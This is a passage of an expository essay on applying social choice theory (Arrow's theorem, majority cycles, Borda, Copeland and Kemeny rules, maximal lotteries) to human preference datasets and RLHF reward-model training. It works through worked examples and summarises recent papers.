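Most preference datasets can't support the six-orders test because only one annotator saw each prompt. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compare their dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones. Anthropic's HH dataset contains judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) records individual preferences in conversations on topics where values differ.

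| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Annotators per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Community Alignment covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66 per cent of its comparisons are not in English. It is the first general preference dataset in which many people judge the same responses, so it comes closest to what the theorems require. However, annotators chose one favourite from four responses and did not rank the rest.

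Knowing each annotator's favourite among three responses is not enough to determine how the responses compare under majority voting. If three annotators rank them x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y, the majority preference cycles, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x. If they instead rank them x > y > z, y > x > z and z > y > x, their favourites are the same, but y beats both of the others. Asking each annotator to choose between the two responses left after their favourite is removed would reveal their full ranking.

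The responses that annotators choose between also limit how much disagreement a dataset can show. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone telling a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, the developer never learns about this disagreement. In their tests, ordinary sampling produced at least one response with traditional values in only 15 per cent of sets of four, averaged across models. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. Earlier datasets may therefore understate how much people's preferences differ.

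*PLURAL* (2026), a later multi-country dataset, cites this work for the claim that PRISM lacks value diversity, but the finding concerned PRISM's candidate responses, not the people who judged them. When *PLURAL* compares itself with Community Alignment, it keeps only the Community Alignment prompts that participants wrote themselves. This leaves 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, against about 18,000 for each country in *PLURAL*. That choice makes sense for training models on national values, but it removes the prompts written in advance, which are the most useful for studying aggregation because different annotators judged the same ones.

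### Users and their tasks

Users mostly ask their own questions, so two users rarely have the same responses to rank, but they do have the model in common. A programmer, a novelist and a translator may agree about every individual answer and still rank three models differently, because each cares mainly about one kind of work.

If users rank models by average performance, weighted by how much time they spend on each task, their preferences are linear, as discussed earlier, with tasks in place of features. Three users who each spend 80 per cent of their time on a different task could reproduce the earlier cycle. Two broad tasks would allow the median rule, but three or more can produce free triples. If one model is better than another at every task, however, no user prefers the worse one and the pair is trivial. So whether users' preferences are rich enough depends partly on whether the candidate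 models have different strengths.

Benchmark results suggest that votes between models could often produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* took six measures of performance, including accuracy, running time and length of output, and treated three at a time as voters choosing between pairs of models. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The criterion was loose, since a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle under any three measures. The study involved no human voters, but it does show that models differ in ways that would produce cycles if some users cared only about accuracy, others only about speed and others only about brevity.

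Tastes also vary. Some users want warmth and others want short answers, and the same user may want different things at work and at home. Separate settings can accommodate much of this variety, but they can't settle which underlying model to use.

### Citizens and their values

For citizens, the best evidence is a survey that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside their dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, about topics such as writing and travel, and picked a favourite from four responses. Three were written to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between, and the fourth was a model's default answer.

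Most of the prompts used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each participant's scores. In every country, the averages clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The 21 language models answering in English fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive region, which contained only 41 per cent of the human scores.

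Some of this spread may be noise. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two scales, or seven on each if the split was even. If everyone had chosen among the three written responses at random, their averages would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.15. The survey shows that people's choices vary, but the averages exaggerate the lasting differences between people. Arrow's theorem requires only that choices vary, since it concerns the rankings people might submit.

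The survey doesn't establish that any three responses are a free triple. Each set of written responses varied along one of two scales, and people who favour either end may all prefer the middle response to the opposite end. In that case, their preferences are single-peaked and majority voting works. But real answers differ on both scales at once, and many participants combined the two kinds of values in different ways. This resembles the earlier case of ideal points in a plane, where any three responses not on one line are a free triple. Citizens' preferences seem likely to be rich enough for the impossibility result to apply on prompts where values matter, though nobody can confirm this without full rankings.

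The two scales also explained little of the difference between countries, while people within each country varied widely. Giving each country its own model would therefore leave most of this disagreement unresolved. Mishra's proposal to build systems for particular groups would need groups whose members share values, and nationality appears to be a poor way to identify them.

### How often majorities cycle

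A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no measured rate of majority cycles among people ranking AI responses. The closest figures concern individual AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports how often a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The rate was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. Using such judges in place of annotators creates a problem even before aggregation, because a social welfare function takes transitive rankings as its input. These rates don't measure how often majority preferences would cycle among people who are each consistent.

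In the absence of measurements, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely majority cycles are in theory in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. If at least three annotators rank n responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

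The simplest assumption, called *impartial culture*, is that each annotator independently picks one of the n! possible rankings of n responses, all equally likely. Under this assumption, at least one majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Three annotators can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the chance is 1 in 18, or 5.6 per cent. If 300 responses are divided into 100 groups of three, the groups are independent under impartial culture, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

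As the number of responses grows, it becomes almost certain that some of them form a cycle, but the chance that any particular three do stays at 5.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few responses. Annotators typically see four, which contain four sets of three, so the chance of a cycle is at most 22 per cent even under this assumption. A cycle also needn't involve the best response. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them.

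Real preferences are not uniform, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the *Luce model*. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator ranks the responses from the top down, drawing each one from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight, so better responses tend to rank higher. The theorem still holds if all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, but its constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators, so it does not give the number of responses needed.

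Adding annotators has a very different effect from adding responses. The theorem in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) keeps the number of annotators fixed, although the paper describes the result as one about a growing pool of them. Suppose x, y and z have weights 3, 2 and 1. An annotator then prefers x to y with probability 60 per cent, y to z with probability 67 per cent and x to z with probability 75 per cent. As the pool grows, the majority preferences settle on the order x, y, z and the chance of a cycle falls to zero. With equal weights, the chance of a cycle among three responses rises to only about 8.8 per cent in a very large pool.

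A reward model can represent a population that follows the Luce model, since the Luce weights rank the responses. The cycles come from sampling only a few annotators when many responses are almost equally good. This is a problem for a developer with three annotators per prompt, but it doesn't support a general claim that the whole population's preferences are cyclic.

The model also leaves out the groups and shared values that make aggregation difficult. Everyone draws from the same distribution, and a person's preference for one religious answer over one secular answer doesn't help predict how they would compare another such pair, as it surely would for real people. Such patterns could make cycles more or less common. If the population contained three equally large groups with the annotators' original rankings, a larger sample would make the cycle more certain. But an odd number of annotators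 would never produce a cycle if everyone's preferences were single-peaked, even with a million responses.

Liu and colleagues also simulate arbitrary mixtures of the six orders and find that about 6 per cent produce a cycle. The simulation treats every mixture as equally likely, so this figure isn't an estimate for real prompts either. Developers could get such an estimate by collecting full rankings of three responses from about a hundred people on many prompts.

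### What a reward model can tell apart

So far, each different response has counted as a separate alternative. There may be fewer alternatives for a reward model, because it scores each response using an embedding, and two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues study how this affects aggregation.

Their example has three responses described by two yes-or-no features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Annotators choose the first over the second two-thirds of the time, and they choose the second over the third and the third over the first at the same rate. An embedding that keeps only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third, so it has to predict an even split between them, although annotators prefer the third by two to one.

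An embedding with both features can tell all three apart, but no scores fit the choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that one response beats another equals the difference between their scores. The three score differences around the cycle must add up to zero, but the odds are two to one each time, so their logarithms add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts choices than the true probabilities would, is the sum of two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same. The *agreement cost* comes from choices that no scores can fit, even after the embedding has merged some responses. A finer embedding reduces the embedding loss but may increase the agreement cost by exposing more cycles. An embedding that merges all responses has no agreement cost,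 because there is nothing left to rank.

They conclude that an embedding of intermediate size may be best, and in tests on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, such embeddings often had the lowest total loss. But if a finer embedding keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, the developer can always copy the coarser model's scores, so the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise. In the three-response example, it is the same for both embeddings, because neither can do better than predicting an even split for every pair. If the total loss is higher with more detail, the cause must be limits on the permitted scores or the way the researchers fitted them, not the preferences alone.

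The division into two parts is still useful. A low agreement cost may mean that people's preferences are compatible, or only that the embedding has merged the responses they disagree about. In the second case, Arrow's theorem still applies, because people's preferences over the actual responses haven't changed. Training the embedding and the scores together doesn't reliably solve the problem. Dong and colleagues show that neither part of the loss is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next, and in their synthetic test the total loss rose over ten rounds.

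### Whether discussion helps

Annotators usually work alone, but citizens can discuss an issue before they rank the options. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether such discussion brings preferences closer to a single scale. They used data from deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in moderated groups and then answers the survey again.

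Their measure is the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked on one common scale. For three options, this means finding the option that the fewest people rank last and subtracting their share from 100 per cent. In panel A above, that option is y, which 4 per cent rank last, so the measure is 96 per cent. In panel B it is again y, but 30 per cent rank it last, so the measure is 70 per cent.

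List and colleagues found that this share generally rose after deliberation. The increase was larger on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally agree more about which option was best. A shared scale requires only that people see what a disagreement is about, so discussion may help produce one even if the disagreement remains.

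It is unclear how far the study's findings would carry over to AI outputs. Comparing surveys from before and after the event can't separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing material. The polls also covered a few policy options that experts had already laid out for debate, whereas chatbot responses may differ in tone, length, caution and values all at once. A group could discuss a general question, such as how cautious a medical chatbot should be, but not thousands of individual responses.

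When people's rankings come closer to fitting a single scale, cycles become less likely but are still possible. Suppose that, after a discussion, 50 people rank three responses x, y, z, another 50 rank them y, z, x, and one person ranks them z, x, y. All but one of the 101 rankings fit a scale with y in the middle. Yet x beats y by 51 votes to 50, y beats z by 100 to 1, and z beats x by 51 to 50.

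## Reward models trained on pooled comparisons

Developers who train reward models rarely see anyone's full ranking. They collect separate comparisons from many people and fit one score to each response. Like majority voting and the Borda count, this procedure is an aggregation rule, so it must violate one of Arrow's conditions whenever annotators may rank three responses in any order. Which condition fails depends on how the developer samples the comparisons and on how freely the scores can vary.

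### From comparisons to scores

Once annotators have compared enough sampled pairs of responses, the developer fits the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a a score r(a) and assumes that an annotator prefers a to b with probability

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance. If annotators chose a over b n(a, b) times, the likelihood of the data is the product of these probabilities, each raised to the power n(a, b). The developer looks for the scores that make this product as large as possible. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns the product into a loss to minimise, which adds up

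n(a, b) × ln(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

over all ordered pairs of responses. The only data in this formula are the counts, so it makes no difference who preferred a to b. In practice, a neural network produces the scores, but it is easier to begin by supposing that each response can have any score at all.

### Why the scores follow the number of wins

If the developer collects the same number of comparisons for every pair, ranking the responses by score is the same as ranking them by wins. At the best-fitting scores, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, which means that each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If a scores higher than b, the model predicts that a is more likely than b to beat any third response, and more likely than not to beat b. The model therefore predicts more wins for a than for b, so a must have won more often.

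If every annotator judges every pair of responses, the number of comparisons a response wins is its Borda count, with last place worth no points. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random also ranks responses by Borda count. They add a small penalty on large scores, because without it a response that wins every comparison has no finite best score. The penalty doesn't change the order. In a test on simulated preferences, the learned scores closely matched the Borda counts.

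Under these assumptions, the social ranking satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except possibly IIA. It is complete and transitive because it orders outputs by numerical score. Weak Pareto holds because if everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and everything that b beats in each person's ranking, so a scores higher. No annotator is a dictator, since everyone's comparisons count equally.

### How a third response changes the order of two others

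Suppose five annotators rank x, y and z. Three of them rank the responses x, y, z in both of the following profiles, and the other two change their minds about z:

| Profile | Three annotators | Two annotators | Wins for x | Wins for y | Wins for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | x, y, z | y, z, x | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Second | x, y, z | y, x, z | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The leader changes from y in the first profile to x in the second, although the same three people prefer x to y in both profiles and the same two prefer y to x, so IIA fails. The leader changed only because those two annotators ranked z lower.

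The Bradley-Terry scores in the first profile are about 1.24 for x, 1.55 for y and 0 for z. These scores predict that 42 per cent of annotators prefer x to y, but 60 per cent actually do. The model can't fit all three comparisons at once, and it scores y above x because y beats z unanimously while x beats z by only three to two.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the first profile, with colours as the alternatives, to argue that standard training can give counterintuitive results. The winner is surprising because most annotators rank x first. But two annotators rank x last and none ranks y last, so a developer who wants an answer that few people dislike might well choose y.

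### Two instructions in one dataset

Annotators may also disagree because they received different instructions. In half of Anthropic's HH dataset, they chose the more helpful response, and in the other half the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each model gave the harmful answer a higher score than a safe one:

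| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both halves falls between the other two. It scores the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, although hardly any of the harmlessness judgements would favour that answer. The experiment confirms that pooling blends the two standards, but it doesn't establish that the blend was a Borda count, because the dataset was not a uniform sample of all pairs.

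Their remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people, or instructions, disagree about the response. When they ranked responses by the bottom end of the range, the best version of the method ranked the harmful answer higher only 13.4 per cent of the time, and its agreement on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent. This ranking still uses one number per response, so Arrow's theorem applies as before.

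### The choice of pairs

The Borda result requires equally frequent comparisons. A developer who compares some pairs more often than others can change the ranking even if nobody's preferences change at all. In the first profile above, 60 per cent of annotators prefer x to y, 60 per cent prefer x to z, and all of them prefer y to z. Suppose the developer collects 100 comparisons of x with z and 100 of y with z, but varies the number of comparisons between x and y:

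| Comparisons of x with y | Wins for x | Wins for y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 140 | y |
| 200 | 180 | 180 | Tie |
| 300 | 240 | 220 | x |

The more often the developer asks about x and y directly, the more the fit reflects the majority's view of those two. The developer can therefore change the outcome by choosing which comparisons to ask about, just as changes in people's opinions of z did in the earlier example. This isn't a failure of IIA in Arrow's sense, since nobody's preferences change.

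Uneven sampling can violate Weak Pareto, as an example constructed from the fitting condition shows. Suppose half of the annotators rank four responses a, b, d, c and the other half rank them d, c, a, b. Everyone prefers a to b and d to c. The developer collects 1,000 comparisons of a with c, 1,000 of b with d, 50 of c with d, and 10 of a with b. Annotators split evenly over a and c and over b and d, so the scores within each of these pairs are nearly equal. The 50 comparisons that d wins against c outweigh the 10 that a wins against b, so the fit places d and b well above c and a. The score of b is about 1.55 higher than that of a, although all ten direct comparisons favour a.

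This could happen unintentionally. If a and c came from an older model and b and d from a newer one, and the developer mostly compared responses from the same model, the few comparisons between models would determine how the two models' responses ranked against each other.

### Copies of the same response

Language models often produce several responses that differ only in wording. An and Du point out that adding such *clones* can change the winner under the Borda count. Suppose 50 annotators rank three responses x, y, z and 20 rank them y, z, x. Then x has 100 pairwise wins, y has 90 and z has 20, so x leads. Now the developer adds an exact copy of z. All 70 annotators prefer y to the copy, but only 50 prefer x to it. The totals become 160 for y and 150 for x, so y leads.

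*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that a training method should be robust to approximate clones, meaning that adding near-copies of existing responses should not significantly change the reward function. This is stricter than the usual condition in voting theory, which only protects the winner, because every score must stay roughly the same. The standard Bradley-Terry fit does not meet this condition, but changing the weights of the comparisons in its loss can fix this.

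Weighting helps when a response has an exact copy. If each comparison of x or y with z or its copy gets half the usual weight, z and its copy together have the same effect as z alone, and x leads again. Near-copies are harder because the developer needs a measure of how similar two responses are, and that measure influences the ranking. Weighting also doesn't fix the original failure of IIA, since z need not resemble x or y.

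Ignoring clones isn't always desirable. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* notes that if the dataset is unrepresentative, extra responses can be valuable as extra data, and perhaps the reward function should change when they are added.

### When standard training follows the majority

A response is a *Condorcet winner* if a majority prefers it to each of the others. In the first profile with five annotators, x is a Condorcet winner but the fit puts y first. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF works well in practice despite such failures because most datasets contain at most one label for each pair of responses. They prove that, in this case, the fit gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one. It also satisfies *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking.

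The reason is clearest when each pair has exactly one label. A response then gets one win for each response it beats, however narrow the margin might have been with more annotators. Counting these wins is called the *Copeland rule*. If the labels form a ranking of four responses, the responses have three, two, one and no wins, and the fit reproduces that order.

However, the "majority" in this theorem consists of a single person for each pair. Suppose the developer asks one randomly chosen annotator from the first profile about each pair of responses. The label for y against z always favours y, while x beats y with probability 60 per cent and beats z with probability 60 per cent. The possible results are:

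| Labels | Probability | Result of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| x beats both others | 36% | x first |
| y beats both others | 40% | y first |
| x beats y, y beats z, z beats x | 24% | Three-way tie |

So y comes first slightly more often than x, although three of the five annotators rank x first. The fit matches the labels, but the labels are a poor guide to what most people want. If one annotator labels all the pairs for a prompt, as in the HH and PRISM datasets, the theorem guarantees only that the scores follow that annotator's preferences.

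The result also assumes that each response has its own score, but a real reward model learns from thousands of prompts at once. If many prompts offer a choice between the same three kinds of answer, and the model gives all answers of the same kind the same score, then single labels from different prompts add up to the original percentages and y wins again. So I doubt that the theorem explains much of RLHF's practical success.

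The suggested change to training is more useful. When several people label the same pair, Xiao and colleagues replace their labels with the majority label before fitting the model. On the first profile, x then beats y and z, and y beats z, so the order is x, y, z. The modified fit implements the Copeland rule and satisfies both majority conditions for any set of preferences.

It still necessarily violates IIA. In the original cycle of three annotators, each response beats one other, so all three responses tie. If the second annotator changes their ranking from y, z, x to y, x, z, then x beats both other responses and moves ahead of y, although no one's preference between x and y has changed. The developer also has to pay several people to label each pair, and a majority of 51 to 49 now counts as much as a unanimous one.

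### Training losses based on other voting rules

A developer could change the loss instead of the labels. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents losses designed to reproduce the Copeland rule and the *Kemeny rule*, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences. In the first profile with five annotators, the order x, y, z contradicts 4 of the 15 preferences and y, x, z contradicts 5, so the Kemeny rule puts x first.

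Counting contradictions directly would not work for training, because small changes to the scores usually leave the count unchanged and so give no indication of how to improve it. The "Soft Kemeny" loss replaces the count with a smooth curve. If an annotator prefers a to b, and Δ is the lead of a over b in score, the loss for that label is

1 / (1 + exp(Δ/τ)),

where τ is a positive number that the developer chooses. As τ approaches zero, the loss approaches 1 when the scores contradict the label and 0 when they agree with it. An and colleagues prove that the best scores then give a Kemeny ranking, or the closest one that the model can represent.

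The argument for their "Soft Copeland" loss is weaker. This loss also rewards agreement with each label, up to a limit, and adds a penalty on large score differences. An and colleagues prove that for any single pair, the best score difference favours the response the majority prefers. They also prove that a smoothed count of a response's wins approaches an exact count, but the wins are determined by the learned scores rather than by annotators, so the count only reproduces the ranking those scores already give. As the curve gets steeper and the penalty smaller, the Soft Copeland loss approaches −1 for every label the scores agree with and +1 for every label they contradict. Minimising the total then means minimising the number of contradicted labels, which is again the Kemeny rule.

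An and colleagues generated artificial preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, some with a clear order, some with near-ties and some with cycles, and gave each alternative its own score. Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority order. The experiments don't settle whether it follows Copeland's rule or Kemeny's, though, because both rules put an alternative first if it beats all the others. Soft Kemeny stayed much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the Bradley-Terry loss did. In another test with several hidden groups, Soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner, while the Bradley-Terry loss often did not.

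These experiments did not include training a language model, where the smooth Soft Kemeny curve may cause difficulties. The Bradley-Terry loss has its largest gradient on the labels that the scores contradict most. The Soft Kemeny curve is almost flat for those labels, so a reward model that starts out confidently wrong about a pair receives almost no correction.

### When the scores must be linear

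So far, the reward model could give each response its own score. In the framework introduced earlier, which Ge and colleagues call *linear social choice*, it must instead rank responses by a weighted sum of their features, as the annotators do. The rule can therefore return only rankings that some set of weights produces. This restriction, which is unusual in voting theory, makes even Weak Pareto hard to satisfy.

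The following example has the same structure as the one in their proof but uses fewer responses. Four responses have scores for detail and accuracy. Ana and Ben give detail a weight of 3 and accuracy a weight of 2. Cleo dislikes detail, so she gives it a weight of −2, and gives accuracy a weight of 1. The developer asks all three about every pair and fits a linear Bradley-Terry model:

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Total for Ana and Ben | Total for Cleo | Fitted score |
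|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 260 | −80 | 1.009 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 240 | −20 | 0.735 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 50 | −10 | 0.174 |
| D | 9 | 12 | 51 | −6 | 0.163 |

All three annotators prefer D to C, but the reward model ranks C above D. The majority's ranking is A, B, D, C. This is also Ana's and Ben's ranking, so a linear model could return it. The fitted model therefore violates both Weak Pareto and pairwise majority consistency.

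The fitted weights are about 0.01556 for detail and 0.00188 for accuracy. To put D above C, the weight on accuracy would have to be more than half the weight on detail. But the same two weights must fit the other five comparisons, in which the annotators disagree and the responses differ by much larger amounts. Fitting those comparisons badly would add more to the loss than the slight reversal of C and D does. If each response could have its own score, the developer could raise D's score without changing the others.

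Ge and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the Bradley-Terry loss. It affects every loss that is lower at some level of agreement with a label than at a tie, provided the loss is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the scores disagree more strongly with the label. For any such loss, there are annotators and responses for which the fit violates both conditions, even though the developer has every annotator's complete ranking and compares all pairs equally often.

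Using the majority's preference on each pair, as Xiao and colleagues suggest, solves only half of this problem. Ge and colleagues show that the resulting linear rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency but not Weak Pareto. No linear rule that uses only majority preferences can satisfy Weak Pareto. Sometimes these preferences form a ranking that no weights can produce, so the rule has to reverse at least one of them. It may reverse a unanimous preference because it doesn't take into account the size of each majority.

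### A rule designed for linear rewards

Their alternative is *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, or LCPO. It first rules out all weights that would reverse any pair on which all annotators agree. It then gives each response one point for every response that a majority considers worse. First place goes to the response with the most points among those that the remaining weights can place first. The rule fills second place in the same way, keeping the first fixed, and continues down the list. In the example, A has three points, B two, D one and C none. Ana's weights produce the order A, B, D, C, so LCPO returns that order.

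LCPO satisfies Weak Pareto and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first whenever more than half of the annotators do. If LCPO ranks a response first, moving that response up in an annotator's ranking keeps it first. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) questions whether a condition about the majority's first choice has a clear meaning for a preference model, which doesn't select a single winner. Developers who care mainly about the best response may still value that condition.

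The rule can't also satisfy IIA, because it has no dictator and linear preferences with unrestricted weights usually form a saturating domain. It also fails *separability*, which requires that if two groups separately arrive at the same ranking, they arrive at it together. The linear version of the Kemeny rule satisfies separability but not Weak Pareto, and An and colleagues' Soft Kemeny loss doesn't prevent this failure when the scores must be linear. Their table of voting rules lists the linear Kemeny rule as satisfying Weak Pareto, which conflicts with this result.

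LCPO is practical for a short list of responses, since a computer can check each possible placement by solving a small system of linear inequalities. It needs only the majority preference for each pair and the unanimous preferences, not complete rankings. A developer could estimate both kinds of preference from samples, though unanimity is hard to establish this way because one unsampled annotator may disagree. Ge and colleagues did not test the rule or its effect on a language model, and they say they aimed to provide a way of comparing methods, not to outperform RLHF.

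### Larger models or more balanced data

Replacing the linear reward model with a more flexible one does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy keep voters' preferences linear but let the reward be a polynomial in the features. They prove that Weak Pareto and pairwise majority consistency can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree d, using three voters and d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 responses for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. Weak Pareto can also fail for a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if its parameters have suitable limits.

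In both proofs, there are more responses than the model can fit separately. Fitting many disputed comparisons uses up the model's flexibility, and it then gets an undisputed comparison wrong. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers, which current language models use. These are worst cases, with responses placed to cause the failure, and the theorems don't show how often a trained reward model would reverse a unanimous preference. Because complete agreement will be uncommon among many annotators, Hollender and Kraiczy consider the condition more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of people.

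Changing the data works better than enlarging the model. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison by the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. They prove that Weak Pareto holds for every comparison, including those not in the training data, if these differences have equal length and cover all directions evenly, and at least two voters' weight vectors point in different directions. The loss must also be convex and bounded below, never decrease as disagreement grows, and have a positive slope at a tie. The Bradley-Terry loss meets these conditions.

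The proof uses the symmetry of the data. With even coverage, a voter's loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and how closely their direction matches that of the voter's own weights. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, we could rotate them towards the direction everyone prefers, without changing their size, so that their direction was closer to every voter's. This would reduce every voter's loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

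Even if the differences cover directions evenly, Weak Pareto can still fail when some differences are longer than others. The developer can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Evening out the directions is harder, and may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones.

In the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, equalising the lengths of the six differences is enough to put D above C, even though six comparisons can't cover all directions evenly. The fit now weights accuracy more than three times as heavily as detail, and the order becomes B, A, D, C. But a majority, Ana and Ben, prefer A to B. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency can fail in this way even with perfectly balanced data.

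They also question whether a developer should want pairwise majority consistency here. Suppose annotators form two groups with different weights, and the data cover all directions evenly. The condition then requires the reward model to adopt the larger group's weights entirely. If the groups make up 51 and 49 per cent of annotators and a few people change sides, reversing the majority, the model must switch to the other group's weights. A developer may prefer a compromise between the two groups that shifts gradually with their sizes.

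## Lotteries over outputs in place of a single ranking

Since a language model samples its responses, a developer could aggregate preferences directly into a lottery over responses, without first ranking the responses. One rule of this kind satisfies versions of all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity, and an existing training method approximates it.

### Maximal lotteries

The majority margin of response a over response b is the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. Imagine a game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice, and the first player scores the margin of their response over the second player's. A *maximal lottery* is a way of choosing at random that never scores below zero on average, whatever the opponent does. If p(a) is the probability of a, and M(a, b) is the margin of a over b, the condition is that

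Σₐ p(a) M(a, b) ≥ 0 for every response b.

Because the game is the same for both players, John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984, and notes that linear programming finds these lotteries efficiently. There is only one such lottery if the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent, according to *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021).

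A Condorcet winner always gets a probability of one. In the three annotators' cycle over the medicine question, every margin is one vote, so each response gets a probability of one third. Against an opponent who always chooses y, for example, the lottery picks x and gains a point a third of the time, picks z and loses a point a third of the time, and picks y and ties the rest of the time.

When the margins in a three-way cycle differ, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier example with 23 voters, x beats y by 12 votes to 11, y beats z by 13 to 10, and z beats x by 15 to 8:

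| Response | Beats | Loses to | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y by 1 | z by 7 | 3 | 3/11 (27%) |
| y | z by 3 | x by 1 | 7 | 7/11 (64%) |
| z | x by 7 | y by 3 | 1 | 1/11 (9%) |

The Borda count puts z first because it beats x by a large margin. In the game, that margin makes z tempting, so a good player often chooses y, which beats z.

Oddly, this means that extra support for a response can make it less likely to be chosen. Suppose one of the voters who rank the responses z, y, x switches to z, x, y. The margin of x over y rises from 1 to 3, but the probability of x falls from 3/11 (27 per cent) to 3/13 (23 per cent).

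Randomising also means that identical requests may receive different answers. With probabilities of one third each, two users who ask about the same medicine get the same response only a third of the time. One may get a direct answer and the other a referral to a doctor, and a user who dislikes the response can ask again until a different one appears. The developer could avoid this by drawing a response once and giving it to everyone. The draw would still be fair beforehand, but two of the three annotators would then prefer the same alternative to the response drawn, as happens with any fixed choice in a cycle. When a prompt has a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it.

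### Giving up transitivity

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, take all lotteries over a finite list of responses as the alternatives and ask whether Arrow's other conditions can hold without transitivity. They require both individual and collective preferences to satisfy three other properties. Under continuity, a strict preference survives small changes to the lotteries. Under convexity, if two lotteries are both better than a third, or both worse, so is any mixture of the two. The third is a technical symmetry condition on indifference.

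Economists usually want preferences to be transitive because transitivity guarantees a best alternative. A cycle can leave a finite list without one, but Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1971 that, even without transitivity, continuity and convexity guarantee a best alternative in any closed and bounded set that contains all mixtures of its members. Choices are also consistent, in that the best lottery in one such set is still best in any smaller such set that includes that lottery.

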